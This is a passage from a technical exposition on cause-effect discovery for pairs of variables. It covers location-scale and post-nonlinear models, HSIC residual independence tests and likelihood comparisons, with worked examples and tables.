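Suppose the joint density of X and Y is proportional to exp(−½(x² + y² + x²y²)). Given X = x, the exponent is −½(1 + x²)y² plus a term without y, so Y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 + x²). We can therefore write Y = E/√(1 + X²), where E is standard normal and independent of X. Swapping X and Y leaves the density unchanged, so X = E′/√(1 + Y²), with E′ standard normal and independent of Y, is an equally good model. The densities and scale functions are smooth and positive everywhere, and the noise is Gaussian in both directions.

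The tie requires X to have a density proportional to exp(−x²/2)/√(1 + x²). If X is standard normal and the mechanism stays the same, no reverse location-scale model fits, because the shape of X's distribution changes with Y. The excess kurtosis of X is about −0.4 among cases with Y = 0 and approaches 0 as Y moves away from zero, a change that would be easy to miss in a small sample.

The lognormal product also has the location-scale form in both directions. In Y = X·N, the spread of Y is proportional to X, and in X = √Y·N′, the spread of X is proportional to √Y. An analyst cannot determine the direction, with or without taking logarithms. Because the variables take only positive values, this pair does not meet Strobl and Lasko's assumption that densities are positive everywhere.

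### Bounded variables

Recall the pair Y = X + E with X and E uniform between −1 and 1, whose points fill a parallelogram. Given Y = y, X is uniform on an interval with centre y/2 and half-width 1 − |y|/2. This gives a reverse model at once:

$$X = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}|Y|\right)U,$$

where U is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y. The location-scale model allows the horizontal slices to vary in length, so it loses the only clue that the linear and additive models had.

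This is consistent with the theorem, which requires X to have unbounded support. Immer and colleagues name the uniform distribution as one that it excludes. The tie can also occur without the kink in |Y|. Points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 give Y = √(1 − X²)·U and, by symmetry, the same model in reverse. In general, a location-scale model fits both ways if the points fill a region evenly and every horizontal and vertical slice through it is a single interval.

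A post-nonlinear model still identifies the direction of the uniform pair. When Y is positive, X ranges from Y − 1 to 1, and when Y is negative, X ranges from −1 to Y + 1. A reverse model would need a new scale for X on which all these intervals are shifted copies of one another. For positive Y, the lower end moves while the upper end stays at 1, so the new scale would have to send 1 to infinity. But for negative Y, the upper end lies inside the range of X and stays finite on any invertible scale, so no reverse model fits.

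Xia and colleagues extend the location-scale result to bounded variables. Their condition concerns the distribution of X at each value of Y, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaled distributions differ in shape, and the possible values of X at each Y form a single interval, no location-scale model fits from Y to X. In the uniform pair, every rescaled distribution is uniform, so the condition fails.

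A modest change to the cause is enough to meet this condition. Keep Y = X + E and the uniform noise, but give X the dome-shaped density ¾(1 − x²) between −1 and 1. Among cases with Y = 0, the density of X is the whole dome. Among cases with Y = 1, X runs from 0 to 1, and its density falls from the peak to zero. No stretching turns one shape into the other, so only the forward model fits. Xia and colleagues conclude that bounded variables need much milder conditions than unbounded ones, which is encouraging for percentages, test scores and other quantities with fixed limits. But the limits must be visible in the data, and a sample with few points near the edges gives little information about where the range of X ends for a given Y.

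### Restricting how the quantiles move

Each class so far specifies an equation and leaves the noise distribution free. Chen, Sun and Du (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect*, restrict a property of the joint distribution instead. Think of a station that is warmer than 90% of the stations at its altitude. Now move up the mountain, always staying at that 90% mark. The *quantile partial effect* is the rate at which the temperature changes along this curve:

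$$\psi(x, y) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,Q(\tau \mid x) \quad \text{at} \quad \tau = F_{Y \mid x}(y),$$

where Q(τ | x) is the temperature that a proportion τ of the stations at altitude x do not exceed. The familiar classes turn out to be restrictions on ψ:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{additive noise:}&\quad \psi = f'(x),\\
\text{location-scale:}&\quad \psi = f'(x) + \frac{s'(x)}{s(x)}\,(y - f(x)),\\
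\text{post-nonlinear:}&\quad \psi = f'(x)\,g'(g^{-1}(y)).
\end{aligned}
$$

Under additive noise, all the quantile curves are parallel. In a location-scale model, they can fan out or draw together, but at each x the slope is a straight-line function of y. (The function G in the location-scale theorem is s times ψ.)

Chen and colleagues assume that, at each x, ψ is a weighted sum of k known functions of y, with weights that may depend on x in any way. The list {1} gives parallel curves, and {1, y} gives the curves of the location-scale model. *Identifiability of causal graphs under nonadditive conditionally parametric causal models* considers causes that change the tail of the effect, for example a Pareto effect with tail index θ(X). If the effect's smallest possible value is 1, then ψ = −(θ′(x)/θ(x))·y log y, so the list needs only the function y log y. No location-scale model can represent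 this change in the tail. A post-nonlinear model with g(z) = exp(eᶻ) can, but its noise is then log-gamma, one of the families that allow ties.

Chen and colleagues infer that Y is the effect if ψ has the assumed form from X to Y but the corresponding quantity from Y to X does not. To work out how often both directions would have the form, they return to the usual assumptions of independent noise and a mechanism that is strictly monotonic in the noise. For a given mechanism and noise distribution, the cause distributions that give both directions the form then lie in a space of at most k + 2 dimensions. With k = 1, this gives the three dimensions that Hoyer and colleagues found for additive noise. The approach does not cover the post-nonlinear model when g is unknown, because the list of functions has to be fixed in advance.

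The bound is finite for any finite list, so in theory a list of fifty functions identifies the direction as generically as a list of two. In a sample, the longer list surely does not work as well, because fifty adjustable functions will closely fit almost any pattern in both directions. The method also needs the causal assumption that true mechanisms produce quantile curves of the listed form.

Chen and colleagues built on Xi, Dance and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect with Causal Velocity Models*, who define the *causal velocity* v(y, x). It is the rate at which the temperature of one particular station would change if somebody raised it slightly and kept its noise the same. For smooth mechanisms that are invertible in the noise, v satisfies

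$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log p(y \mid x) = -\frac{\partial v}{\partial y} - v\,\frac{\partial}{\partial y} \log p(y \mid x),$$

the equation for the density of a moving fluid, with x in the role of time. The noise distribution does not appear in it, so Xi and colleagues can restrict v and leave the noise alone. A velocity that is quadratic in y, for instance, gives mechanisms outside both the additive and the location-scale class. Chen and colleagues proved that v equals the quantile partial effect under these assumptions. The velocity is defined by a hypothetical intervention on a single station, but one can calculate it from the joint distribution once one accepts that the station would keep its rank.

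### Choosing a class

The examples show that a larger class can change the answers, not just weaken them. In the table below, "tie" means that the class fits in both directions, and "neither" means that it fits in neither direction.

| Pair | Linear | Additive | Post-nonlinear | Location-scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X + E, Gaussian | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Y = X + E, uniform | X to Y | X to Y | X to Y | Tie |
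| Y = −X + E, Gumbel | X to Y | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Y = arcsinh(X) + E, with X = sinh(W) | Neither | X to Y | Tie | X to Y |
| Y = X·N, lognormal | Neither | Neither | Tie | Tie |
| Y = E/√(1 + X²), symmetric density | Neither | Neither | Neither | Tie |

The location-scale model orients the arcsinh pair because the distribution of X changes in shape as well as spread, from symmetric when Y = 0 to skewed when Y = 4. The post-nonlinear model orients the uniform pair, as shown above. Someone who tried every class and reported whichever gave an answer would get a direction for three of the six pairs, but would have to ignore at least one tie for each. The defensible approach is to choose the class first, from what is known about the measurement and the mechanism, and to accept a tie if that class gives one.

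Some evidence suggests that spread is worth modelling. Xia and colleagues applied a method for finding causal influence on both centre and spread to measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells. It recovered 13 of the 20 arrows in a network that biologists widely accept, and 4 of the 13 showed up only in the spread. The test involved a whole network rather than a single pair, and the accepted network may contain mistakes.

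Even the larger classes fail when the data omit an intermediate variable. In the earlier example with Z = X + E₁ and Y = Z² + E₂, the skewness of Y is about 1.5 at X = 0 and about 0.6 at X = 5, so the relation between X and Y has no location-scale form. Zhang and Hyvärinen think this may be one reason such methods miss indirect causes. They add that a failure to fit might reveal that an intermediate variable exists, but they do not know how to recover it.

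| Class | Contains | What the cause can change | What it cannot orient | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: Y = bX + E | None of the others | The centre, along a straight line | Pairs with X and E both Gaussian | A straight trend, constant spread and clearly non-Gaussian residuals |
| Additive: Y = f(X) + E | Linear | The centre, along any curve | Linear Gaussian pairs, the Gumbel pair and a few other monotonic cases | Residuals with the same spread and shape throughout, and a calibrated instrument for each variable |
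| Post-nonlinear: Y = g(f(X) + E) | Additive, and positive multiplicative noise | The centre, with spread and shape following from it | The five listed cases, including Gaussian noise with f invertible and f(X) Gaussian | An uncalibrated or nonlinear scale, or a single transformation of Y that evens out the residuals |
| Location-scale: Y = f(X) + s(X)E | Additive, and positive multiplicative noise | The centre and the spread, separately | Every additive tie, the lognormal product, evenly filled regions and others not yet listed | A spread that changes where the centre does not, with residuals that keep their shape after division by the spread |
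| Quantile partial effect built from k known functions of y | Additive if the list includes 1, location-scale if it includes 1 and y | Whatever the listed functions allow | For a given mechanism and noise, a family of cause distributions with at most k + 2 dimensions | Prior knowledge of how the quantiles move, such as a cause that changes a Pareto tail |

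## Deciding by testing whether the residuals are independent

The identifiability theorems take the exact joint distribution as given. An analyst with a few hundred pairs has to estimate the function, compute the residuals, and judge from the sample whether they are independent of the supposed cause. Hoyer and colleagues published a procedure for this together with their theorem on additive noise:

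1. Test whether X and Y are dependent. If they are not, stop.
2. Fit a curve f̂ that predicts Y from X.
3. Compute the residual y − f̂(x) for every case.
4. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X.
5. Exchange X and Y, and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Compare the two results.

The first step is necessary because an additive noise model with a constant function fits independent variables in both directions. Peters and colleagues later extended the procedure to networks as RESIT (regression with subsequent independence test), and proved that it finds the right graph if the joint distribution is known exactly.

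In the last step, an analyst can either set a threshold for each test and name a direction only if exactly one model passes, or pick the direction with the weaker dependence. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, found that software often uses the second method.

### Fitting the curve

It may seem that step 2 requires a search through all possible functions, but one function is enough. If Y = f(X) + E, the mean of Y among cases with X = x is f(x) plus the mean of E. Subtracting this conditional mean from Y leaves E minus its own mean, which is independent of X. Conversely, if subtracting the conditional mean leaves residuals that are independent of X, the conditional mean can serve as f. So, as Mooij and colleagues show, an additive noise model from X to Y exists exactly when

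$$Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \ \text{ is independent of } X,$$

provided that the means exist. If the conditional mean fails, every other function fails too. Ordinary regression estimates the conditional mean, so any good regression method will do.

Correlation cannot replace the independence test, as we saw for straight lines. The conditional mean even leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with *every* function h of the predictor (as long as the variances are finite):

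$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])\big] = 0.$$

Correlating the residuals with X² or log X therefore does not help, and the same is true in the reverse direction. The evidence has to come from other features of the residuals, such as whether their spread or skewness changes with the supposed cause.

Hoyer and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, which treats the unknown curve as a random draw from a distribution over curves and estimates its smoothness from the data. They got much the same results with two other regression methods. They assumed Gaussian noise in the regression, although the model class allows any noise. They found this acceptable as long as the noise was not too far from Gaussian, but warned that outliers may require a different method.

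How closely the fitted curve follows the data matters more than which regression method is used. A curve that is too stiff leaves part of the trend in the residuals, so the test may reject a correct model. If the curve is too flexible, it also fits the noise. In the extreme case it passes through every point, and the residuals are all zero and therefore independent of any variable. Hoyer and colleagues warn that overfitting can thus lead an analyst to accept a model that should be rejected.

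Fitting the curve on one half of the data and computing the residuals on the other half prevents the curve from following the noise in the test cases, but leaves fewer cases for each task. Mooij and colleagues call this data splitting, and call using all the data for both tasks data recycling. Recycling requires the estimated curve to be accurate at the points used to fit it, which accuracy on new data does not guarantee. They give a contrived counterexample that adds a narrow spike of height 1 to the curve at every training point. New cases almost never land on a spike, so the error on new data still vanishes as the sample grows, while the error at the training points stays at 1. The choice between splitting and recycling seems to matter less with the regression methods used in practice, and it made little difference in Mooij and colleagues' experiments.

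### Measuring dependence with HSIC

For step 4, Hoyer and colleagues used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ determines how quickly it falls. For N cases with supposed causes $x_i$ and residuals $\hat e_i$, the sample formula is

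$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{N} \bar K_{ij} L_{ij}.$$

The matrix K contains the similarity $k(x_i, x_j)$ of the supposed causes for every pair of cases, and L contains the similarity of the residuals for the same pairs. H has 1 − 1/N on the diagonal and −1/N everywhere else. Multiplying K by H on both sides gives $\bar K = HKH$, in which every row and column adds up to zero. Roughly, an entry of $\bar K$ is positive if two cases are more alike in X than their similarity to the other cases would suggest. The sum is large if such pairs also tend to have similar residuals.

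Four cases are enough to see how this works. Let X be 0, 0, 1 and 1, and take a kernel so narrow that it is 1 for equal values and practically 0 for all others. In data set A the residuals are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so their spread changes with X. In data set B they are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so they have the same distribution at both values of X. The correlation with X is zero in both data sets. The matrices are

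$$
K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
L_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
L_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Centring turns every 1 in K into 1/2 and every 0 into −1/2. For data set A, all six ones in $L_A$ are multiplied by 1/2, so the sum is 3 and HSIC is 3/9 = 1/3. For data set B, four of the ones are multiplied by 1/2 and the other four by −1/2, so HSIC is 0.

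With an unlimited sample, HSIC is a sum of squared covariances between functions of X and functions of the residual. With Gaussian kernels, the family of functions is large enough that the sum is zero only if X and the residual are independent. This is an advantage over the covariance of the squares alone, which can be zero even when the variables are dependent, as the earlier three-valued example showed.

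In a finite sample, HSIC depends on the bandwidth ℓ. If ℓ is far too small, every case resembles only itself, both matrices have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and HSIC equals 1/(N − 1) whatever the data. If ℓ is far too large, all cases look alike, and centring reduces K, and therefore HSIC, to zero. A common rule, the median heuristic, sets ℓ to the median distance between two different values in the sample. This makes the result independent of the units, which is useful when the residuals are in degrees in one direction and in metres in the other.

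A sample rarely gives an HSIC of exactly zero, even under independence, so a test has to compare the observed value with the values that independence would typically produce. We can estimate those by shuffling the residuals among the cases many times and recomputing HSIC after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an HSIC at least as large as the observed one. Hoyer and colleagues instead approximated the distribution of HSIC under independence with a gamma distribution, which is faster.

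### The first experiments

Hoyer and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated data from

$$Y = X + bX^3 + E.$$

In the simulations, X and E were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and their absolute values were raised to a power q, keeping the signs. Both stay Gaussian when q = 1, while a larger q gives heavier tails and a smaller q gives lighter ones. Each data set had 300 pairs, and the test rejected a model if the p-value was below 2%. Every setting was repeated 100 times to count how often each direction passed.

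When b = 0 and q = 1, the model is linear and Gaussian, so no test can separate the directions. With b at 0 and q far enough from 1, the procedure accepted the forward model and rejected the reverse one, as the theory of linear non-Gaussian models predicts. It did the same with q at 1 and b far enough from 0, both for positive b, where the function always increases, and for negative b, where it rises in some places and falls in others. Close to the linear Gaussian case, 300 pairs were not enough to separate the directions.

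The next tests used real data, where additive noise can hold at best approximately. The p-values below are for the hypothesis that the residuals are independent of the supposed cause, so a small value is evidence against the model.

| Data | First variable | Second variable | p-value, first to second | p-value, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser | Duration of an eruption | Time until the next eruption | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
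| Old Faithful geyser, shifted by one step | Time between two eruptions | Duration of the later eruption | Below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 500 abalone (sea snails) | Age, from rings in the shell | Length of the shell | 0.19 | Below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 349 German weather stations | Altitude | Mean temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In the first geyser result and the abalone result, the model in the accepted direction passes the test comfortably and the reverse model fails badly, as one would hope. The abalone result is a little surprising because the spread of the lengths changes with age, so the noise is not quite additive. In that sample, the departure from additive noise was too small for the test to reject the model.

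The result for the weather stations is less clear. Hoyer and colleagues conclude that it agrees with common sense, since the test clearly rejects the model in which temperature causes altitude. But the p-value for the model in which altitude causes temperature is 0.017, so the test rejects that model too at the 2% level they used in their simulations. The case for altitude as the cause is therefore that its model fits much better than the reverse, even though it fits poorly.

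The shifted geyser data show how such a comparison can go wrong. Neither model fits: one has a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ and the other a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone who chose the direction with the larger p-value would conclude that the duration of an eruption affects the wait *before* it. Hoyer and colleagues avoided this mistake by rejecting both models. The case for altitude is better, because a p-value of 0.017 is at least close to what a correct model might give, but it relies on the same kind of comparison.

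(Nobody should take the smallest p-values literally. A value of 10⁻¹⁵ comes from the far tail of the gamma approximation, where a small error in the shape of the curve can change the result by orders of magnitude. With 1,000 shuffles, one could say only that the p-value is probably below about 0.001.)

### Why a correct model can fail the test

The p-value of 0.017 may mean that temperature at a given altitude does not have exactly additive noise. But it could also come from the regression. The estimated residual is

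$$\hat e = Y - \hat f(X) = E + \big(f(X) - \hat f(X)\big),$$

and the term in brackets is a function of X. Suppose that the fitted curve is half a degree too high for stations above 2000 metres and correct elsewhere. The residuals then average −0.5 degrees on the high mountains and zero lower down, so they depend on altitude even if the true noise does not. The standard threshold for HSIC assumes that the analyst observes the noise itself, and it can therefore be too strict for estimated residuals. Overfitting works in the other direction, by making the residuals look more independent than they should, so the net effect on a particular p-value is hard to guess.

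Wornbard, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semiparametrically Efficient Inference for Kernel Measures of Noise Heterogeneity* that splitting the data between the regression and the test does not solve the problem. If the regression uses only a few cases, the fitted curve is inaccurate and the test rejects correct models too often. If it uses most of the cases, few are left for the test, which often misses real dependence. In their simulation of a pair with a known direction, the split test rejected the correct model at roughly the intended rate of 5% only when 80% of the sample went into the regression. The remaining 20% was too small for the test to reject the reverse model reliably.

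Sen and Sen (2013), in *On Testing Independence and Goodness-of-fit in Linear Models*, apply HSIC to the residuals of a linear regression and set the threshold by a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on artificial samples generated from the data. They prove that this threshold is valid in large samples. Their test checks linearity and the independence of the noise together, since a failure of either makes the residuals depend on the predictor. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theory that would supply a valid threshold for additive noise models with arbitrary curves.

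Wornbard and colleagues now provide a correction for the effect of regression error on HSIC. They correct the underlying covariances first and square them afterwards. The usual correction instead estimates how much the error changes HSIC and subtracts it, which relies on the slope of HSIC. Because HSIC is a squared quantity, that slope is zero when the residuals are independent, and the usual correction vanishes. Wornbard and colleagues also rotate the roles of the cases, so that each one helps to fit the curve for other cases and also takes part in the test. In simulations with 500 cases, the corrected test rejected correct models at close to the intended rate, and it detected dependence more often than a shuffling test that also used the whole sample. The test's guarantee holds only for large samples, and one of its conditions is that the typical error of the regression shrinks faster than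 $n^{-1/4}$ as the sample size n grows.

### Comparing the directions without a threshold

Mooij and colleagues avoid the threshold altogether. They assume from the start that an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction, compute HSIC both ways, and choose the direction with the smaller value. They prove that this procedure is consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing the right direction approaches 1 as the sample grows. The conditions are:

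- The joint distribution satisfies an additive noise model in one direction and not in the other.
- The kernel is bounded, never negative and Lipschitz continuous (its slope is limited), and the product of the kernels for the two variables is *characteristic*, which ensures that HSIC is zero only under independence. A Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth meets all of these requirements.
- In both directions, the expected mean squared difference between the estimated and the true conditional mean, at the cases used for testing, goes to zero.

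Many standard regression methods meet the last condition under data splitting whenever X and Y have finite variances. Data recycling requires a separate proof that the errors at the training points vanish, because of examples like the one with the spikes.

The central step of the proof limits the damage that regression error can do. Let δ be the root mean square difference between the estimated and the true residuals, λ the largest slope of the kernel for the residuals, and C the largest value of the kernel for the supposed cause. Then

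$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(x, \hat e) - \widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(x, e)\big| \;\leq\; 32\,\lambda\, C\, \delta.$$

As the sample grows, δ goes to zero and HSIC for the estimated residuals approaches its true value. The true value is zero in the right direction and positive in the wrong one, so the right direction eventually has the smaller HSIC.

The bound is enough for a proof but too loose to supply a threshold. In some experiments, Mooij and colleagues standardised the variables and used Gaussian kernels with a bandwidth of 0.5. The constant 32λC is then about 55, so the bound allows a regression error of 0.01 standard deviations to change HSIC by 0.55. That is more than the HSIC of 1/3 for data set A above, where the dependence was obvious. The theorem also gives no sample size at which the answer becomes reliable.

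The usual practice departs from the theorem in two further ways. The proof needs a fixed bandwidth, but the median heuristic chooses it from the data, and Mooij and colleagues knew of no consistency result for adaptive bandwidths. They also did not show that Gaussian process regression meets the condition for data recycling. These look more like gaps in the proof than faults in the method.

The assumption that exactly one direction fits matters much more. If neither fits, HSIC approaches a positive number in each direction as the sample grows, and the procedure chooses the direction with the smaller value. The theorem gives no reason to believe that this is the causal direction. For the weather stations, the p-value of 0.017 is mild evidence that either this assumption fails or the threshold was too strict. The corrected test of Wornbard and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations.

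### Fitting a post-nonlinear model

In the post-nonlinear model Y = g(f(X) + E), subtracting the conditional mean no longer isolates the noise, so the analyst has to undo the outer function first. Zhang and Hyvärinen therefore look for two functions, $l_1$ as an estimate of f and $l_2$ as an estimate of the inverse of g, such that

$$\hat E = l_2(Y) - l_1(X)$$

is as close as possible to independent of X. In the thermistor example, $l_2$ would turn resistance back into something like temperature, and $l_1$ would describe how that temperature depends on altitude.

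Least squares cannot find these functions, because it could make the differences as small as it liked by shrinking both functions towards a constant. Zhang and Hyvärinen instead minimise the mutual information between X and Ê. Replacing Y by Ê changes the entropy of the pair by the average of $\log|l_2'(Y)|$, provided that $l_2$ is invertible, and so

$$I(X; \hat E) = H(\hat E) - \mathbb{E}\log|l_2'(Y)| + H(X) - H(X, Y).$$

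The last two terms do not depend on the functions, so only the first two need to be minimised, which is equivalent to maximising a likelihood. The first term is lower when the noise is more concentrated, and the second offsets any change that comes only from rescaling. For example, doubling both functions changes the two terms by log 2 in opposite directions.

Zhang and Hyvärinen represent $l_1$ and $l_2$ by two neural networks and adjust them step by step to reduce the mutual information. They then test whether Ê is independent of X, for instance with HSIC, and do the same with X and Y exchanged.

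Fitting a post-nonlinear model is harder than regression, and not only computationally. Regression estimates the conditional mean, regardless of how the later independence test turns out. Here the fit minimises the same dependence that the test is meant to detect, and it does so in the wrong causal direction as well as the right one. Mooij and colleagues describe similar trouble with an earlier proposal to fit additive noise models by minimising HSIC directly. The search can end in one of many local minima, the result depends strongly on the bandwidth, and the minimisation may make the residuals depend on one another. One can fit additive noise models by regression instead, but not post-nonlinear models.

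Keropyan, Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Rank-Based Causal Discovery for Post-Nonlinear Models*, point out that the fit can succeed for the wrong reason. If both networks learn constant functions, the estimated noise is constant and therefore independent of X. The model rules this out by requiring g to be invertible, but an ordinary neural network need not be. In 2020, Uemura and Shimizu addressed the problem by adding a network that has to reconstruct Y from $l_2(Y)$, which is impossible if $l_2$ is constant. *Enabling Causal Discovery in Post-Nonlinear Models with Normalizing Flows* (2024) instead keeps the outer function invertible by building its estimator on *normalizing flows*, which are neural networks that are invertible by construction.

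Invertibility doesn't prevent the second failure, overfitting. If $l_1$ is flexible enough relative to the sample size, it can match $l_2(Y)$ at every data point. All the estimated noise values are then zero, and both directions pass the test.

Keropyan and colleagues avoid this by estimating the inner function without measuring dependence at all. They assume that g is increasing, so it doesn't change the order of the cases. Whichever of two cases has the larger f(X) + E also has the larger Y. If the noise is standard normal, the probability that case j has a larger Y than case i is

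$$P(Y_j > Y_i \mid x_i, x_j) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(x_j) - f(x_i)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If f is 1 higher for case j, for example, this probability is 76%. The method chooses the f that makes the observed order of all pairs of cases most likely, and g plays no part in this. It then estimates the inverse of g from the ranks of Y, computes the noise, and only then measures dependence with HSIC. A second version does not need Gaussian noise.

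Keropyan and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks of four and seven variables, with quadratic inner functions and a cube root as the outer function. The Gaussian version reversed fewer arrows than both RESIT and a network version of Uemura and Shimizu's method in almost all settings, even when the noise was not Gaussian. It did better with strong noise than with weak, because the size of f can be inferred from the order of the cases only if noise sometimes reverses that order.

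The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because RESIT assumes additive noise, which the cube root violates, and because Keropyan and colleagues had their own method fit quadratic functions, which was the true form. With real data the analyst would have to choose the form, and one with too many parameters could bring overfitting back. Even a perfect estimator could not identify the direction in some post-nonlinear models, because the estimated noise would be independent of the supposed cause in both directions.

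## Deciding by comparing likelihoods

Another way to decide is to fit a model in each direction and pick the direction that gives the observed pairs the higher probability. This requires no independence test or kernel, but it does require an assumption about the noise distribution. If that assumption is right, the direction with the higher likelihood is also the one with the more nearly independent residuals. A wrong assumption can give the wrong direction the higher likelihood, and more data then only make the mistake look more certain.

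### Likelihood and dependence in one equation

Take any function f and replace the pair (X, Y) by (X, Y − f(X)). For each value of X this only shifts Y, so the entropy of the pair stays the same:

$$H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y - f(X)) - I(X;\, Y - f(X)).$$

The same holds in the other direction for any function r. Since both expressions equal H(X, Y), subtracting one from the other gives

$$\big[H(X) + H(Y - f(X))\big] - \big[H(Y) + H(X - r(Y))\big] = I(X;\, Y - f(X)) - I(Y;\, X - r(Y)).$$

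Mooij and colleagues take this identity from a 2014 paper by Kpotufe and colleagues. The left side of the identity compares likelihoods. An additive noise model from X to Y gives a pair (x, y) the density $p_X(x)\,p_E(y - f(x))$. If both densities are correct, the average negative logarithm of this product over a large sample approaches H(X) + H(Y − f(X)). The direction with the smaller entropy sum therefore has the higher likelihood, and by the identity its residuals also share less information with the supposed cause.

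The uniform pair Y = X + E, with X and E between −1 and 1, shows the size of the effect. X and E each have entropy log 2, so the forward sum is 2 log 2 = 1.386 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). In the reverse direction, Y has a triangular density between −2 and 2, with entropy log 2 + 1/2 = 1.193 nats. The residual R = X − Y/2 has a triangular density between −1 and 1, with entropy 1/2, so the reverse sum is 1.693 nats.

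The gap of 0.307 nats per observation equals the mutual information between Y and R. It is also the mutual information of the diamond in the first section, because Y and R form the same rotated square at a different scale. The gaps add up over observations, so with 100 pairs the forward model's likelihood is typically about e^30.7, or 20 trillion, times the reverse model's.

In a location-scale model the residual is Z = (Y − f(X))/s(X). Dividing by s(X) changes the entropy, and Immer and colleagues point out that the likelihood has to include a term for this:

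$$H(X) + H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log s(X)] = H(X, Y) + I(X; Z).$$

For the uniform pair, the reverse location-scale model from earlier was X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2)U, with U uniform between −1 and 1. The average of log(1 − |Y|/2) is −1/2, so the reverse total is 1.193 + 0.693 − 0.5 = 1.386. This equals the forward model's total, as it must when both directions fit.

### The cost of assuming the wrong noise

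The calculation used the true densities, including the triangular ones that somebody fitting the reverse model would have to discover. Suppose an analyst assumes a density q where the true one is p. The average negative log likelihood then rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D = \int p \log(p/q)$, which is zero only if q equals p. The score for X causing Y becomes

$$H(X, Y) + I(X; \hat E) + D_X + D_{\hat E},$$

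where Ê is the residual and the two divergences measure how badly the assumed densities describe X and Ê. The first term is the same in both directions, and the second is the evidence about the direction. The divergences have nothing to do with causation, but they count just as much.

If we model every variable in the uniform pair as Gaussian, for instance, the two directions tie exactly. The best Gaussian for a variable with variance v gives an average negative log likelihood of ½ log(2πe·v). The variances are 1/3 and 1/3 in the forward direction and 2/3 and 1/6 in the reverse direction. Both products are 1/9, so both totals are 1.739 nats. The dependence of the reverse residuals still adds 0.307 nats to the reverse total, but triangular densities are closer to Gaussian than uniform ones, which lowers it by 0.307 nats.

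Other assumptions favor the wrong direction instead of producing a tie. The table gives the average negative log likelihood of the uniform pair in nats, where a lower value means a better fit.

| Assumed densities and model | X to Y | Y to X | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True densities, straight line | 1.386 | 1.693 | X to Y |
| True densities, location-scale | 1.386 | 1.386 | Tie |
| Gaussian, straight line | 1.739 | 1.739 | Tie |
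| Gaussian, location-scale | 1.739 | 1.586 | Y to X |
| Laplace, straight line | 2.000 | 1.882 | Y to X |

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. A triangular density fits it poorly, but a uniform density fits it worse, so comparing likelihoods wrongly selects the effect as the cause. The analyst correctly assumed a linear relation and additive noise, but assumed the wrong shape for the noise distribution.

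### The scores in use

The most direct way to avoid assuming the wrong distribution is to estimate the entropies from the data without specifying one. Mooij and colleagues describe a score that adds the estimated entropy of the supposed cause to that of the residuals. Other researchers have proved this score consistent under technical conditions, and it is quicker to compute than a measure of dependence. However, rounding can distort the score, because many entropy estimators use the gaps between neighbouring values, and repeated values make those gaps zero. In the weather data, the estimated entropy of the rounded temperatures would be too low, which would favour temperature as the cause.

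The Gaussian score needs only variances:

$$\log \mathrm{Var}(X) + \log \mathrm{Var}(Y - \hat f(X)).$$

The score is consistent if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian and the function is nonlinear. The comparison does not depend on units, unlike the comparison of squared errors, which picked the variable with the smaller variance. Recording altitude in kilometres, for example, lowers the score by the same amount in both directions. When the fitted functions are straight lines, the score cannot identify the direction. The residual variance is (1 − ρ²)Var(Y) in one direction and (1 − ρ²)Var(X) in the other, so the two scores are equal for every data set.

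For linear models with non-Gaussian noise, Hyvärinen and Smith proposed comparing the likelihoods of the two directions in 2013. Once all variables and residuals have variance 1, the log likelihood ratio per observation is

$$\big[H(Y) + H(R)\big] - \big[H(X) + H(E)\big].$$

Among variables with variance 1, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, 1.419. The ratio therefore favours the direction in which the cause and the residual, taken together, are further from Gaussian. Independent component analysis similarly searches for the least Gaussian combinations. In the uniform example, after rescaling to variance 1, X and E each have entropy 1.242, while Y and R each have entropy 1.396.

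One can replace the entropies by fourth moments, which are easier to estimate. If X causes Y and both are standardised, then

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^3Y - XY^3] = \rho^2(1 - \rho^2)\,k,$$

where k is the excess kurtosis of X. If Y is the cause, the right side changes sign and k belongs to Y. The uniform pair gives −0.3. That points to X only for somebody who knows that the cause has light tails; assuming heavy tails reverses the answer, as it did with the Laplace density.

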